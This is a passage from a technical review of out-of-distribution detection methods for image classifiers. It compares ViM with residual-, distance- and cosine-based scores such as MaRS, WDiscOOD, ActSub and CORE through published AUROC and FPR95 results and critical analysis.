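In the first example, this gives 1 for (2, 0) and 100 for (0, 2).

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, apply this distance to residuals from medical images. They replace the projection onto a principal subspace with an autoencoder, a small network trained to compress each feature to 128 numbers and reconstruct it. The residual r is the feature minus its reconstruction, and the score is rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the ID residuals. The method uses no class labels or logits.

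On microscope images of cells, over 90% of the residuals' variance lay in fewer than a third of the directions. For each direction, Di Salvo and colleagues divided the outliers' average squared residual by that of the ID images. The ratio was 1.64 times as high in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones, which supports giving the low-variance directions more weight. However, the outliers were breast cell images from the far-OOD group. The unweighted length of the autoencoder's residual already reached an AUROC of 99.87% on that group, so weighting could improve detection there very little.

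The next table gives AUROCs (in percent) for three of the five tests and the average of all five. The X-ray test uses adults as ID data and children as outliers, and the skin test separates two broad types of lesion. Mahalanobis++ scales each feature to length one before computing the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

| Score | Cells, near-OOD | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
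| Length of the autoencoder residual | 77.80 | 92.73 | 50.90 | 81.56 |
| Length of the PCA residual | 82.92 | 92.90 | 57.25 | 85.03 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 83.80 | 93.09 | 57.24 | 85.34 |
| MaRS | 83.43 | 94.00 | 59.24 | 86.01 |

MaRS was 4.5 points better than the plain length of an autoencoder residual, but only 1 point better than that of a PCA residual. Much of the gain from weighting therefore offset the loss from replacing PCA with an autoencoder. Di Salvo and colleagues don't report results for a variance-weighted PCA residual, which would be the closest test of adding this weighting to ViM.

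The benefit also depends on the features. MaRS did worse on features taken after the network's final normalisation layer, which evens out the variances. On convolutional networks, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier usually improved the Mahalanobis distance by removing the low-variance directions, so giving those directions more weight doesn't always help.

### Distances to class centres

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *WDiscOOD*, combine a variance-weighted distance with class information, again without logits. The score takes four steps to compute.

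1. **Whiten the features.** Rescale them so that the variance within classes is the same in every direction.
2. **Find the discriminants.** These are the directions in which the class centres differ most, relative to the variation within classes.
3. **Measure the class distance.** Project the input onto the top discriminants and compute its distance a to the nearest class centre.
4. **Measure the remaining distance.** In all other directions, compute the distance b to the centre of the whole training set.

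The outlier score is a + αb. Chen and colleagues use 1,000 discriminants and α = 5 for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 feature dimensions, and 500 discriminants and α = 1 for ViT-B/16. They set the weight α directly, whereas ViM calculates its own from the training data.

WDiscOOD is closer to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance than its description suggests. The centres of 1,000 classes differ in at most 999 directions. With 1,000 discriminants, the centres therefore coincide in the remaining directions, and b is also the distance to every class centre there. By Pythagoras, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

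√(a² + b²)

WDiscOOD weights the same two lengths differently. If the whitened coordinates are independent with a variance of 1, a typical ID image has a ≈ 31.6 and b ≈ 32.4. Equal small changes in a and b then have about the same effect on the Mahalanobis distance, whereas in WDiscOOD with α = 5, a change in b has five times the effect of an equal change in a. The identity is only approximate for ViT-B/16, because 500 discriminants leave some class differences in the other directions.

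Chen and colleagues tested the scores on six sets of outliers: Textures, SUN, Places, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. The table gives averages in percent.

| Score | ResNet-50, AUROC | ResNet-50, FPR95 | ViT-B/16, AUROC | ViT-B/16, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of ViM's residual | 84.01 | 56.72 | 92.44 | 34.59 |
| Distance b alone | 86.56 | 53.74 | 93.72 | 30.35 |
| ViM | 84.91 | 53.70 | 94.25 | 27.53 |
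| Mahalanobis distance | 86.64 | 53.20 | 94.27 | 27.22 |
| WDiscOOD | 87.23 | 49.85 | 94.44 | 26.38 |

The distance b beat the length of ViM's residual by 2.6 points of AUROC on ResNet-50 and 1.3 points on ViT-B/16. Chen and colleagues conclude that the remainder contains information shared by all classes, and that the distance to a common centre uses this information better than a length does. But the two scores differ in their whitening and directions too. On ViT-B/16, they also scaled features to length one for their own method, but say the residual score follows ViM's settings, which don't include that step.

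In a separate test, removing the whitening lowered the AUROC of the full WDiscOOD score on ResNet-50 from 87.23% to 81.17%, below that of ViM's residual alone. Measuring Mahalanobis distances after finding the discriminants recovered most of the loss, raising the AUROC to 86.20%. On this network, accounting for variance therefore improved AUROC more than adding the class distance did, which raised the AUROC of b by only 0.7 points. Removing the whitening had less effect on ViT-B/16, lowering the AUROC from 94.41% to 93.52%.

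By FPR95, the class distance worked better on SUN, Places and iNaturalist, and b worked better on Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. The class distance seems to play much the same role as the logits in ViM. But the ResNet-50 results are a poor test of whether it can replace the logits, because log-sum-exp alone had an AUROC of 49.84% on that network, no better than guessing.

Chen and colleagues also varied both settings on ResNet-50. They tried eight values of α from 0.01 to 100, and the sum beat both of its parts over a wide range. They then tried between 10 and 2,000 discriminants, and performance improved at first before levelling off. For each number of discriminants, though, they reported the best result over all values of α, so this test doesn't show how a fixed α would perform.

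WDiscOOD needs no classification layer, so it also works on image encoders without one. On CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, it reached an AUROC of 75.74%, compared with 75.31% for the Mahalanobis distance and 67.22% for the nearest-neighbour score. WDiscOOD still needs labelled ID images to locate the class centres.

The relative Mahalanobis distance discards the evidence from the remainder that WDiscOOD multiplies by five. It takes the squared distance to each class and subtracts the squared distance under a single distribution fitted to all the classes. *MahaVar* (2026) describes this as normalising the class distances against a global reference distribution to improve near-OOD detection. In directions where the class centres coincide, the two squared distances are equal, so they cancel.

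Zöngür and colleagues list results for a ResNet-50 that fit this difference. The relative distance had an AUROC 1.1 points higher than log-sum-exp on near-OOD images, but 3.1 points lower on far-OOD images. Directions that all classes share seem to help mainly with outliers that look very unlike the training data.

### Comparing directions

Points on opposite sides of a centre can be the same distance from it. Zöngür and colleagues' detector, ActSub, compares directions instead of distances. It uses a singular value decomposition of the classifier's weights to split the feature into a "decisive" part, which strongly affects the logits, and an "insignificant" part, which has little effect on them.

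For the insignificant part, ActSub computes the cosine between the input and each image in a random 10% of the training set, then averages the highest cosines. Call this average c. For the decisive part, it applies SCALE, an existing method that enlarges a feature by an amount that depends on its strongest values, and computes log-sum-exp from the result. With the sign chosen so that familiar inputs score high, the full score is

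[−ln(1 − c)]^λ × log-sum-exp of the scaled decisive part

The logarithm spreads out cosines close to one, mapping 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 to 1.61, 2.30 and 4.61. With λ = 2, an input with an average cosine of 0.8 needs about twice the log-sum-exp of one with 0.9 to get the same score.

Zöngür and colleagues chose λ on held-out outliers and got 2 for ResNet-50, 1 for ViT-B/16 and 0.5 for MobileNetV2. The differences reflect how useful the cosine is on each network. The cosine score alone had an average AUROC of 89.90% on ResNet-50 but only 76.20% on MobileNetV2 across iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. Adding it to the decisive part's score raised the average by 1.9 points on ResNet-50 and 0.4 on MobileNetV2.

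The whole gain on ResNet-50 came from Textures, where the AUROC rose from 89.09% to 97.66%. On the other three sets, the AUROC fell by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Residual lengths also tend to help most on Textures, so the direction appears to detect many of the same outliers as the length.

Zöngür and colleagues computed the cosine on different parts of the feature. The next table gives the resulting AUROCs for ResNet-50 on the OpenOOD test sets, first for the cosine alone and then for the product.

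| Part used for the cosine | Near-OOD, alone | Far-OOD, alone | Near-OOD, product | Far-OOD, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive part | 70.18 | 76.34 | 81.89 | 92.47 |
| Whole feature | 71.75 | 87.77 | 84.11 | 96.00 |
| Insignificant part | 67.51 | 92.74 | 84.24 | 96.96 |
| No cosine | – | – | 84.90 | 93.58 |

Removing the decisive part from the cosine raised its far-OOD AUROC by 5 points but lowered its near-OOD AUROC by 4. In the product, using the insignificant part instead of the whole feature changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points on near-OOD images and 1 point on far-OOD images. The last row shows that the cosine slightly harmed near-OOD detection but helped far-OOD detection.

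Zöngür and colleagues argue that the insignificant part of the feature is useful because it is isolated from training. The loss has no gradient along directions that don't affect the logits, so they argue that the network behaves there much as it did with its random initial weights. This argument is incomplete because the classifier's weights change during training, so a direction that doesn't affect the logits at the end may have affected them earlier. The layers before the classifier also produce both parts of the feature, so changes that improve the decisive part can alter the insignificant part too.

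The choice of directions matters more than the use of a cosine. In the earlier comparison of subspaces, the cosine alone had a far-OOD AUROC 21 points lower with the PCA residual than with the weight-based split. When Zöngür and colleagues used PCA to define both parts of the score, adding the cosine to the logit score raised the far-OOD AUROC only slightly, from 96.10% to 96.17%, and lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 80.97% to 80.40%.

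ActSub doesn't need to store features from a tenth of the training set, which takes a lot of memory. With cluster centres numbering 0.1% of the training images, the product still reached 83.73% on near-OOD images and 96.85% on far-OOD images.

### A typical direction for each class

ActSub compares an input with training images of any class. CORE, the hybrid that Yang and colleagues propose, compares it only with the predicted class. It first removes the part of the feature that lies along the predicted class's weight vector w:

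x⊥ = x − (x · w / ‖w‖²) w

Yang and colleagues average x⊥ over the training images of each class and scale the result to length one to get the class's mean direction m. The feature part of the CORE score is the cosine between x⊥ and the mean direction of the predicted class. CORE standardises this cosine and the log-sum-exp score on ID data and adds them, so a higher score indicates that the input is more like the ID data.

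The remainder x⊥ is much larger than ViM's residual. For a ResNet-50, it has 2,047 dimensions and contains nearly all the directions that distinguish the other 999 classes. An outlier should have a low cosine if it activates the predicted class's weights but otherwise doesn't resemble that class. A misclassified ID image may also have a low cosine, because CORE compares it with the wrong class.

Fitting CORE takes little data, since each class needs only one direction. Yang and colleagues used about 13 images per class for ImageNet, and using the full training set raised the average AUROC by at most 0.8 points. Scoring each input requires two inner products and a subtraction in addition to the usual logits.

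The next table gives AUROCs for CORE and its two parts, averaged over eight outlier sets. The ID data are CIFAR-100 for the first two networks and ImageNet-1K for the others. The last two columns give the correlation between the two parts, first on ID images and then averaged over the outlier sets.

| Network | Log-sum-exp | Cosine | CORE | Gain over better part | Correlation, ID | Correlation, OOD |
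|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 1.8 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| WideResNet | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 3.6 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 2.4 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 2.0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Swin-B | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

CORE beat both of its parts, the cosine and log-sum-exp, on all five networks. The cosine did better than log-sum-exp on ImageNet but worse on CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to the CIFAR networks' smaller feature vectors, which they think give noisier estimates of the remainder. They did not test the effect of vector size separately from the other differences between the networks and datasets.

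The averages don't show that CORE did worse than log-sum-exp alone on some outliers that resemble the training classes. On ResNet-18, its AUROC against CIFAR-10 images was 77.4%, compared with 79.2% for log-sum-exp. On ResNet-50, its AUROC on SSB-Hard was 67.6%, compared with 70.3%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE is weak on very similar classes, whose remainders can point in the same direction as those of the ID class. For example, an unfamiliar breed of dog may share most of its features with a familiar one.

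Yang and colleagues also measured how much higher the average cosine is for ID images than for outliers. The gap was about 0.05 to 0.09 on the convolutional networks, 0.27 on ViT-B/16 and 0.33 on Swin-B. They conclude that transformers have stronger class-specific structure outside the predicted class's weight. But a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean better detection, which also depends on how much the cosines vary. The cosine had a slightly higher AUROC on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/16, although the gap on ResNet-50 was only a third as large.

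One likely reason for the small gaps on convolutional networks is that their features can't be negative, so features of all classes point in broadly similar directions. Removing a single weight direction changes this little. CORE doesn't subtract the overall mean feature first, so outliers may have fairly high cosines too.

### Length against direction

Yang and colleagues criticise ViM for measuring a single length across all classes instead of a direction for each class. Their results show that the direction is useful, but not that it is better than a length, because the two methods use different remainders. CORE's remainder contains almost the whole feature, while ViM's residual leaves out the directions in which the training features have the greatest squared length. A direct test would score the length and the direction of the same remainder, but Yang and colleagues don't report the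 length of CORE's remainder, x⊥, as a score.

A cosine ignores the residual's length. In the example with dogs and cats, the typical dog residual is (2, 0). An outlier with the residual (20, 0) has a cosine of 1 with that direction, the highest possible value, even though its residual is ten times as long as the typical one. A detector that uses only the cosine will accept it. Using only the length will instead let through an outlier with the residual (−2, 0), which has an ordinary length but the lowest possible cosine.

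A mean direction is also a poor summary of a class whose residuals point in several directions. If half of a class's residuals are near (2, 0) and the other half near (−2, 0), their average is close to zero and its direction depends mostly on noise. The cosine is then close to −1 or 1 for nearly every member of the class.

A length can also use class information. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's benchmark includes a version of the PCA reconstruction error that reconstructs the feature separately for each class, divides each error by the feature's length, and keeps the smallest result. In the example with dogs and cats, a subspace fitted to one class could represent both halves of that class even if they pointed in opposite directions, which a single mean direction can't do.

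### Do the two parts of CORE fail independently?

Yang and colleagues argue that CORE is robust because its two parts come from perpendicular components of the feature. They write that this makes the parts' failures "approximately independent" and provides a stronger guarantee than simply combining two scores. The argument has two gaps.

The first gap is that log-sum-exp depends on more than the component along the predicted class's weight. Suppose two classes have the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The features (4, 0) and (4, 3.9) are both predicted as the first class and have the same component along its weight, (4, 0). Their log-sum-exp scores are 4.02 and 4.64, because the second feature also has a high logit for the other class. That logit comes entirely from the remainder, (0, 3.9), which the cosine also uses.

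Yang and colleagues argue that neural collapse limits this overlap because the class weights then spread out at equal angles. But equal angles alone seem to leave the overlap large. With 1,000 classes, the cosine between any two weight vectors would be −1/999, so the other classes' weight vectors would lie almost entirely in the remainder. The overlap shrinks only if the features also collapse, since the remainder then contains little that affects the other logits.

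In practice, the overlap has little effect. For a confident prediction, log-sum-exp is almost equal to the largest logit, which depends only on the component along the predicted class's weight. Using the largest logit instead fits the argument better and lowered CORE's average AUROC only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

The second gap is that perpendicular components can still be statistically dependent. For example, if blurring an image shrinks its whole feature, both components get shorter. CORE's cosine ignores length, which removes this dependence, but others can remain. A picture of a wolf that closely resembles a dog may have both a high logit for "dog" and a remainder typical of dogs. Log-sum-exp and the cosine would then both fail on that image.

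The measurements also show that perpendicularity can't be what keeps the correlation between the two scores low. The components are exactly perpendicular in all five networks, yet the correlation on ID images ranges from 0.06 to 0.49.

Yang and colleagues' main evidence is two correlations, 0.30 for ResNet-18 with house numbers as outliers and 0.40 for ResNet-50 with ImageNet-O. These may overstate the dependence. Their plots show ID images and outliers together, and both scores tend to be higher for ID images, so combining the groups creates a correlation even if the scores are unrelated within each group. With equal numbers of ID images and outliers, two independent, normally distributed scores that each have an AUROC of 80% would have a combined correlation of about 0.26. On ResNet-18, the correlations within the groups were only 0.08 and 0.07.

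The correlation also does not predict how much CORE improves on its better part. The gain was largest on WideResNet, at 3.6 points, compared with 1.8 to 2.5 points on the three networks with correlations of 0.10 or less, though Yang and colleagues say that WideResNet's higher correlation explains why CORE ranked relatively poorly there. Combining two parts of similar strength can help despite a moderate correlation, and on WideResNet the two parts' AUROCs were less than a point apart.

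A smooth minimum is low whenever either part is low, so it is closer than a sum to the logical "or" that Yang and colleagues intend. Its average AUROC was 83.8%, compared with 84.9% for the sum. Moderate evidence from both parts, which a minimum mostly ignores, therefore seems to matter. The weighting of the parts mattered less, as any weight between 0.3 and 0.7 gave an average of at least 84.1%. Without standardising or otherwise rescaling the parts, the average fell to 82.1%.

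### Scores with and without logits

Of these new scores, only ActSub and CORE are hybrids that use logits. The table compares them with ViM and with the scores that use features or weights alone.

| Score | Measurement | Source of class information | Uses logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | Length of the residual | Logits | Yes |
| MaRS | Length weighted by variance | None | No |
| WDiscOOD | Two distances weighted by variance | Class centres | No |
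| ActSub | Cosine with training images | Weights and logits | Yes |
| CORE | Cosine with the class's mean direction | Predicted class and logits | Yes |
| ClaFR | Share of the feature inside a subspace | Weights | No |
| RecOE | Difference between two squared residuals | Labels, during training | No |

Leaving out the logits helps when the classifier is weak. In Di Salvo and colleagues' medical tests, the PCA residual alone had an average AUROC of 85.03%, while ViM had 57.36%. The logits came from a linear layer they trained on top of a fixed network, and that layer's maximum softmax probability had an average AUROC of only 55.80%. These poor logits probably explain much of ViM's failure.

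ClaFR, the method in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, needs neither logits nor training data. It keeps the leading singular directions of the weights, up to 90% of the sum of the singular values, and measures

‖Uᵀx‖ / ‖x‖

where the columns of U are those directions. A high value means that most of the feature lies in directions that strongly affect the classifier. This ratio resembles NuSA's, but dropping the weakest directions gives ClaFR something to measure even when the weights span the whole feature space. The division by ‖x‖ is essential. The paper replaces the reconstruction error with the projected length, and the two rank inputs in the same order only if every feature has the same length.

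On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, ClaFR averages 89.2% across five outlier sets, compared with 86.8% for NECO and 83.6% for ViM. On MobileNet, the averages are 83.6%, 80.2% and 75.9%, although ViM outperforms ClaFR by 3.0 points on Textures and 9.5 points on ImageNet-O. Information about how the training features vary, which ClaFR does not use, may be especially useful for these outliers.

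Shen and colleagues' RecOE doesn't use logits in its outlier score either. It takes the squared length of the input's residual from the ID subspace and subtracts the squared length of its residual from a subspace learned from example outliers. This measures whether the input looks more like the ID data or the example outliers, so an input that fits neither subspace can get an ordinary score.

On ImageNet-1K, RecOE reached an average AUROC of 91.06%. A version that trained and tested with only the ID subspace reached 90.58%, so the second residual added about 0.5 points. Retraining the network along with the subspaces mattered more, since the AUROC was only 88.18% with the network fixed. Mahalanobis++ reached about the same AUROC, 88.14%, without any example outliers.

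RecOE's ranking also depended on which outliers it was trained on. Shen and colleagues ran another test with 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as example outliers. RecOE's AUROC was 80.78%, against 85.78% for ordinary outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give uncertain predictions on the example outliers. RecOE still had the lower FPR95, at 63.57% against 69.17%.

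## When a hybrid beats its own parts

In the 2022 experiments, ViM had a higher AUROC than both the residual and log-sum-exp in 23 of 24 comparisons. Other researchers have since tested it on different networks and outliers, usually as a baseline for their own scores, and it has beaten its parts much less consistently. Many of their papers give results for log-sum-exp but not for the residual alone, so ViM can be compared with only one of its parts.

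### All three scores side by side

Ben Ammar and colleagues tested log-sum-exp, the residual and ViM on the same networks when they proposed NECO. On ImageNet-1K, ViM beat both of its parts on all five outlier sets with SwinV2 and on three of the five with ViT-B/16. The CIFAR results below, shown as AUROCs in percent, were more mixed. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Network | Training data | Outliers | Log-sum-exp | Residual | ViM | ViM beats both |
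|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 98.63 | 98.49 | 98.81 | Yes |
| ViT | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.92 | 96.95 | 99.50 | No |
| ViT | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 92.68 | 94.63 | 94.78 | Yes |
| ViT | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 96.68 | 92.43 | 95.55 | No |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.46 | 76.06 | 85.11 | No |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.96 | 90.21 | 94.87 | Yes |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.25 | 45.99 | 67.61 | No |
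| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 76.40 | 72.52 | 86.13 | Yes |

ViM's worst result was with the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 images. These outliers usually had slightly shorter residuals than the ID images, which put the residual's AUROC below 50%. Adding the residual to log-sum-exp lowered the AUROC by 7.6 points and raised the FPR95 from 83.76% to 90.08%. But ViM's largest gain in the table was with the same network on house numbers, where it beat the better of its two parts by almost 10 points.

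ViM's default D leaves no residual on a ResNet-18, so Ben Ammar and colleagues must have used a smaller value here. A different choice might change the results in these rows.

### How good the weaker part must be

A weak residual can hurt ViM even if it doesn't point the wrong way. Suppose the two terms in ViM's sum are uncorrelated and follow bell curves with equal spreads, and that outliers only shift the averages. If outliers shift the better term by d₁ standard deviations and the weaker one by d₂, the sum separates the groups by

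(d₁ + d₂) / √2

This exceeds d₁ only if d₂ is more than about 0.41 × d₁. In terms of AUROC, the requirement is:

| AUROC of the better part | AUROC the weaker part needs |
|---|---|
| 75% | 61% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 95% | 75% |

For the CIFAR-10 outliers, log-sum-exp had an AUROC of 75.25%. Adding an uninformative residual, with an AUROC of 50%, would lower this to about 68.5%. With the actual residual, whose AUROC is 45.99%, the formula gives 66.0%, close to ViM's 67.61%. Most of the drop therefore comes from adding noise to the score, and only a little from the outliers tending to have smaller residuals than in-distribution data.

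The residual met this requirement in the other three rows where ViM lost to log-sum-exp, so meeting it is not enough. Combining two scores helps less when they tend to be high for the same images, and a correlation of 0.5 within each group raises the factor from 0.41 to 0.73. With that correlation, the residual for the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100 would need an AUROC of 78%, but it had 76.06%. Giving the residual too much weight could also explain the losses.

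### Outliers close to the training classes

One would expect the residual to be weak on near-OOD images, because an unfamiliar class that resembles a familiar one may vary in the same feature directions. Zöngür and colleagues, who proposed ActSub, list results for a ResNet-50 on the OpenOOD test sets that fit this. ViM did worse than log-sum-exp on the near-OOD sets, with an AUROC of 72.08% against 75.89% and an FPR95 of 71.35% against 68.56%. It did better on the far-OOD sets, with an AUROC of 92.68% against 89.47% and an FPR95 of 24.67% against 38.40%.

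Textures probably accounts for most of the far-OOD gain. Zöngür and colleagues also collected published ResNet-50 results for individual test sets. In those, ViM's AUROC was 10.8 points higher than log-sum-exp's on Textures, but 2.5 points lower on iNaturalist, 4.8 lower on SUN and 4.5 lower on Places. OpenOOD counts the iNaturalist plants as far-OOD. If the differences on Textures and iNaturalist were about the same in OpenOOD, ViM would have gained only about one point on OpenImage-O.

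An average can hide this pattern completely. Yang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 against eight outlier sets when they proposed CORE, and ViM and log-sum-exp both averaged 80.3%. The individual AUROCs were quite different:

| Outliers | Group | Log-sum-exp | ViM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 79.2 | 72.0 | −7.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Near | 80.3 | 76.2 | −4.1 |
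| Places | Far | 77.3 | 74.1 | −3.2 |
| SVHN | Far | 83.5 | 84.8 | +1.3 |
| LSUN | Far | 85.5 | 86.8 | +1.3 |
| iSUN | Far | 84.4 | 86.0 | +1.6 |
| MNIST | Far | 73.1 | 75.9 | +2.8 |
| Textures | Far | 79.4 | 86.3 | +6.9 |

The tie depends on having six far-OOD sets and only two near-OOD sets. If the two groups counted equally, ViM would be about 2 points behind.

The pattern doesn't hold for every network. In Ben Ammar and colleagues' CIFAR tests, it reversed for the vision transformer, where ViM beat both parts on the other CIFAR dataset but lost to log-sum-exp on house numbers. On Swin-B, Yang and colleagues found that ViM improved on log-sum-exp for all eight ImageNet outlier sets. The gain was only 0.2 points on SSB-Hard but 3.7 on NINCO, which is also near-OOD. It was largest on ImageNet-O, at 10.6 points, but those images were selected because a classifier gives them wrongly high confidence.

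### Five networks and two metrics

The next table gives Yang and colleagues' averages for all five networks. The team fitted ViM on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, but on only about 1% of the ImageNet training images.

| Training data | Network | AUROC, log-sum-exp | AUROC, ViM | FPR95, log-sum-exp | FPR95, ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 76.5 | 76.3 |
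| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 77.2 | 78.5 | 81.9 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16 | 79.3 | 77.4 | 60.7 | 79.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | Swin-B | 84.0 | 89.6 | 44.8 | 47.2 |

The small fitting sample put ViM at only a slight disadvantage. Fitting it on 10% or all of the ImageNet training images added less than a point of AUROC on each network. With all the images, ViM's loss on ViT-B/16 shrank from 1.9 to 1.2 points. By comparison, the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC on the same transformer rose from 44.8% with 1% of the images to 77.8% with all of them.

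On Swin-B, ViM raised the AUROC by 5.6 points but also slightly raised the FPR95, the share of outliers accepted at the usual threshold. On ViT-B/16, it lowered the AUROC modestly and worsened the FPR95 by 18 points. Averaged over the five networks, ViM's AUROC was 1 point higher than log-sum-exp's, but its FPR95 was 3.1 points worse.

A few ID images with very long residuals could cause this. Suppose 6% of the ID images score higher than every outlier, and the other 94% score lower than every outlier. The AUROC is still 94%, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images has to accept every outlier too. A user who plans to set such a threshold should check FPR95 before adding the residual, even if the AUROC improves.

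### What pretraining changes

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran ViM and log-sum-exp on 26 ImageNet classifiers, using their manually checked NINCO images as outliers. They computed the AUROC for each of the 64 outlier classes and averaged the results. ViM had the higher average on 24 of the 26 networks.

Seven of the network types appear both with ImageNet-21K pretraining and without any pretraining. The numbers 384 and 224 are the input image sizes in pixels.

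| Network | No pretraining: log-sum-exp | ViM | Pretrained: log-sum-exp | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 384 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 92.7 | 94.0 |
| SwinV2-B | 75.0 | 81.1 | 85.8 | 89.9 |
| DeiT3-B, 384 | 66.6 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 89.0 |
| DeiT3-B, 224 | 74.8 | 84.0 | 74.8 | 87.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.6 | 82.5 | 85.8 | 92.5 |
| BiT | 75.6 | 77.9 | 82.5 | 92.2 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 71.8 | 80.1 | 82.7 | 87.9 |

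ViM had a higher AUROC with the pretrained version in every row, by 3.6 to 14.3 points. Log-sum-exp usually improved too, so pretraining did not consistently increase ViM's lead over it. The lead grew for ViT, BiT and the DeiT3 with smaller images, and shrank for the other four.

The scores may be higher because the pretraining data included some of the outlier classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this by separating the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K from those that don't. They found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped with the two groups.

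The kind of pretraining also matters. One of the most accurate classifiers in the comparison was an EfficientNet-B7 trained with "noisy student", in which a network learns from another network's labels for a huge collection of extra photographs. But ViM did worse than log-sum-exp on this classifier. Its AUROC was 74.6%, compared with 78.6% for log-sum-exp, and it accepted 89.2% of outliers on average, compared with 61.5%.

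Some of ViM's largest leads over log-sum-exp are due more to log-sum-exp doing poorly than to the residual. On the ConvNeXt without pretraining, ViM was 17.9 points ahead of log-sum-exp but only 1.4 points ahead of the maximum softmax probability, which scored 81.1%. Adding the residual to log-sum-exp mostly made up for a poor choice of logit score. ViM again does less well on FPR95, beating log-sum-exp on 19 of the 26 networks rather than 24.

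Bitterwolf and colleagues don't report the residual alone, so we can't tell from these results whether adding the logits improved on it. Their synthetic images give a clue about where the features fail. With ConvNeXt, ViM accepted every plain black, white and grey image, whether or not the network was pretrained. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses no logits, also accepted them all, while the maximum softmax probability rejected them all. So the features of these blank images must be fairly ordinary by both feature measures. On at least 21 of the 26 networks, ViM failed more than one of the 17 synthetic tests, where failing means accepting over 10% of a test's images.

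### ID images among the outliers

Mislabelled test sets make it harder to judge these gains. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 57% of the images they checked from Species, a set of plant, animal and fungus photographs. Removing those images lowered the false positive rate by 25.6 points with the maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent mistakes on Species were images that contained an ImageNet class.

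The clean data also changed how the detectors ranked. With a pretrained vision transformer, ViM was best on the older test sets, but the Mahalanobis distance was best on NINCO. Contamination may not be the only reason, because NINCO also contains different kinds of outliers.

Contamination with ID images could explain ViM's near-OOD loss on ResNet-50 only if those images are unusual in a way that affects ViM and the score that beats it differently, for example because the familiar object is small or in the background. Half of the near-OOD average comes from SSB-Hard, where Bitterwolf and colleagues counted 41.6% ID images. If those were ordinary ID images, every detector would have an AUROC of 50% on them, and a true lead of 10 points would shrink to 5.8 but not become a loss.

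### Leading scores across training methods

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied the network, the training method and the dataset together. They trained each configuration five times, ranked 22 scores, and grouped the best score with those that were not statistically distinguishable from it. They compared outliers only with correctly classified ID images, so no score gained or lost by flagging the classifier's mistakes.

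On VGG-13, the older convolutional network, log-sum-exp and the largest logit led most consistently for near-OOD images. ViM and the residual seldom reached the leading group. One exception was training with Deep Gamblers, which lets the network assign some probability to abstaining when it is unsure. It brought the residual into some of the leading groups for far-OOD images.

On fine-tuned vision transformers, ViM was among the best-performing scores for both near-OOD and far-OOD images, while the residual alone was among them only for far-OOD images. This suggests that the logits contributed more on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, ViM and the residual were the only scores in the top group for far-OOD images, so adding the logits made no detectable difference there.

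Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict the leading scores from a network's degree of neural collapse, without using any outliers. They fitted the prediction on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, where it produced a shortlist of about eight of the 22 scores. Compared with always using the best single score, the shortlist cut the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 55% to 80%. But on ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. Users of those networks can't yet rely on measurements of neural collapse to decide whether to add a residual.

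On medical images, the residual is worth testing alone as well as in the hybrid. In Di Salvo and colleagues' tests, the PCA residual was almost 28 points ahead of ViM because the classifier's logits were so poor. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a medical benchmark, OpenMIBOOD, on which feature-based scores lead, but also another medical study in which no score beat the maximum softmax probability across every kind of failure. They caution that their own results may not carry over to object detection or segmentation, where a model labels individual regions or pixels.

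### Why the published numbers conflict

Papers often name a network only by its architecture, although training can completely change its features and logits. The following AUROCs all come from ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1K.

| Source | Outliers | Log-sum-exp | ViM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Eight sets | 82.0 | 82.4 | +0.4 |
| Zöngür and colleagues | Near-OOD sets | 75.89 | 72.08 | −3.8 |
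| Zöngür and colleagues | Far-OOD sets | 89.47 | 92.68 | +3.2 |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | NINCO | 81.2 | 81.3 | +0.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Six sets | 49.84 | 84.91 | +35.1 |

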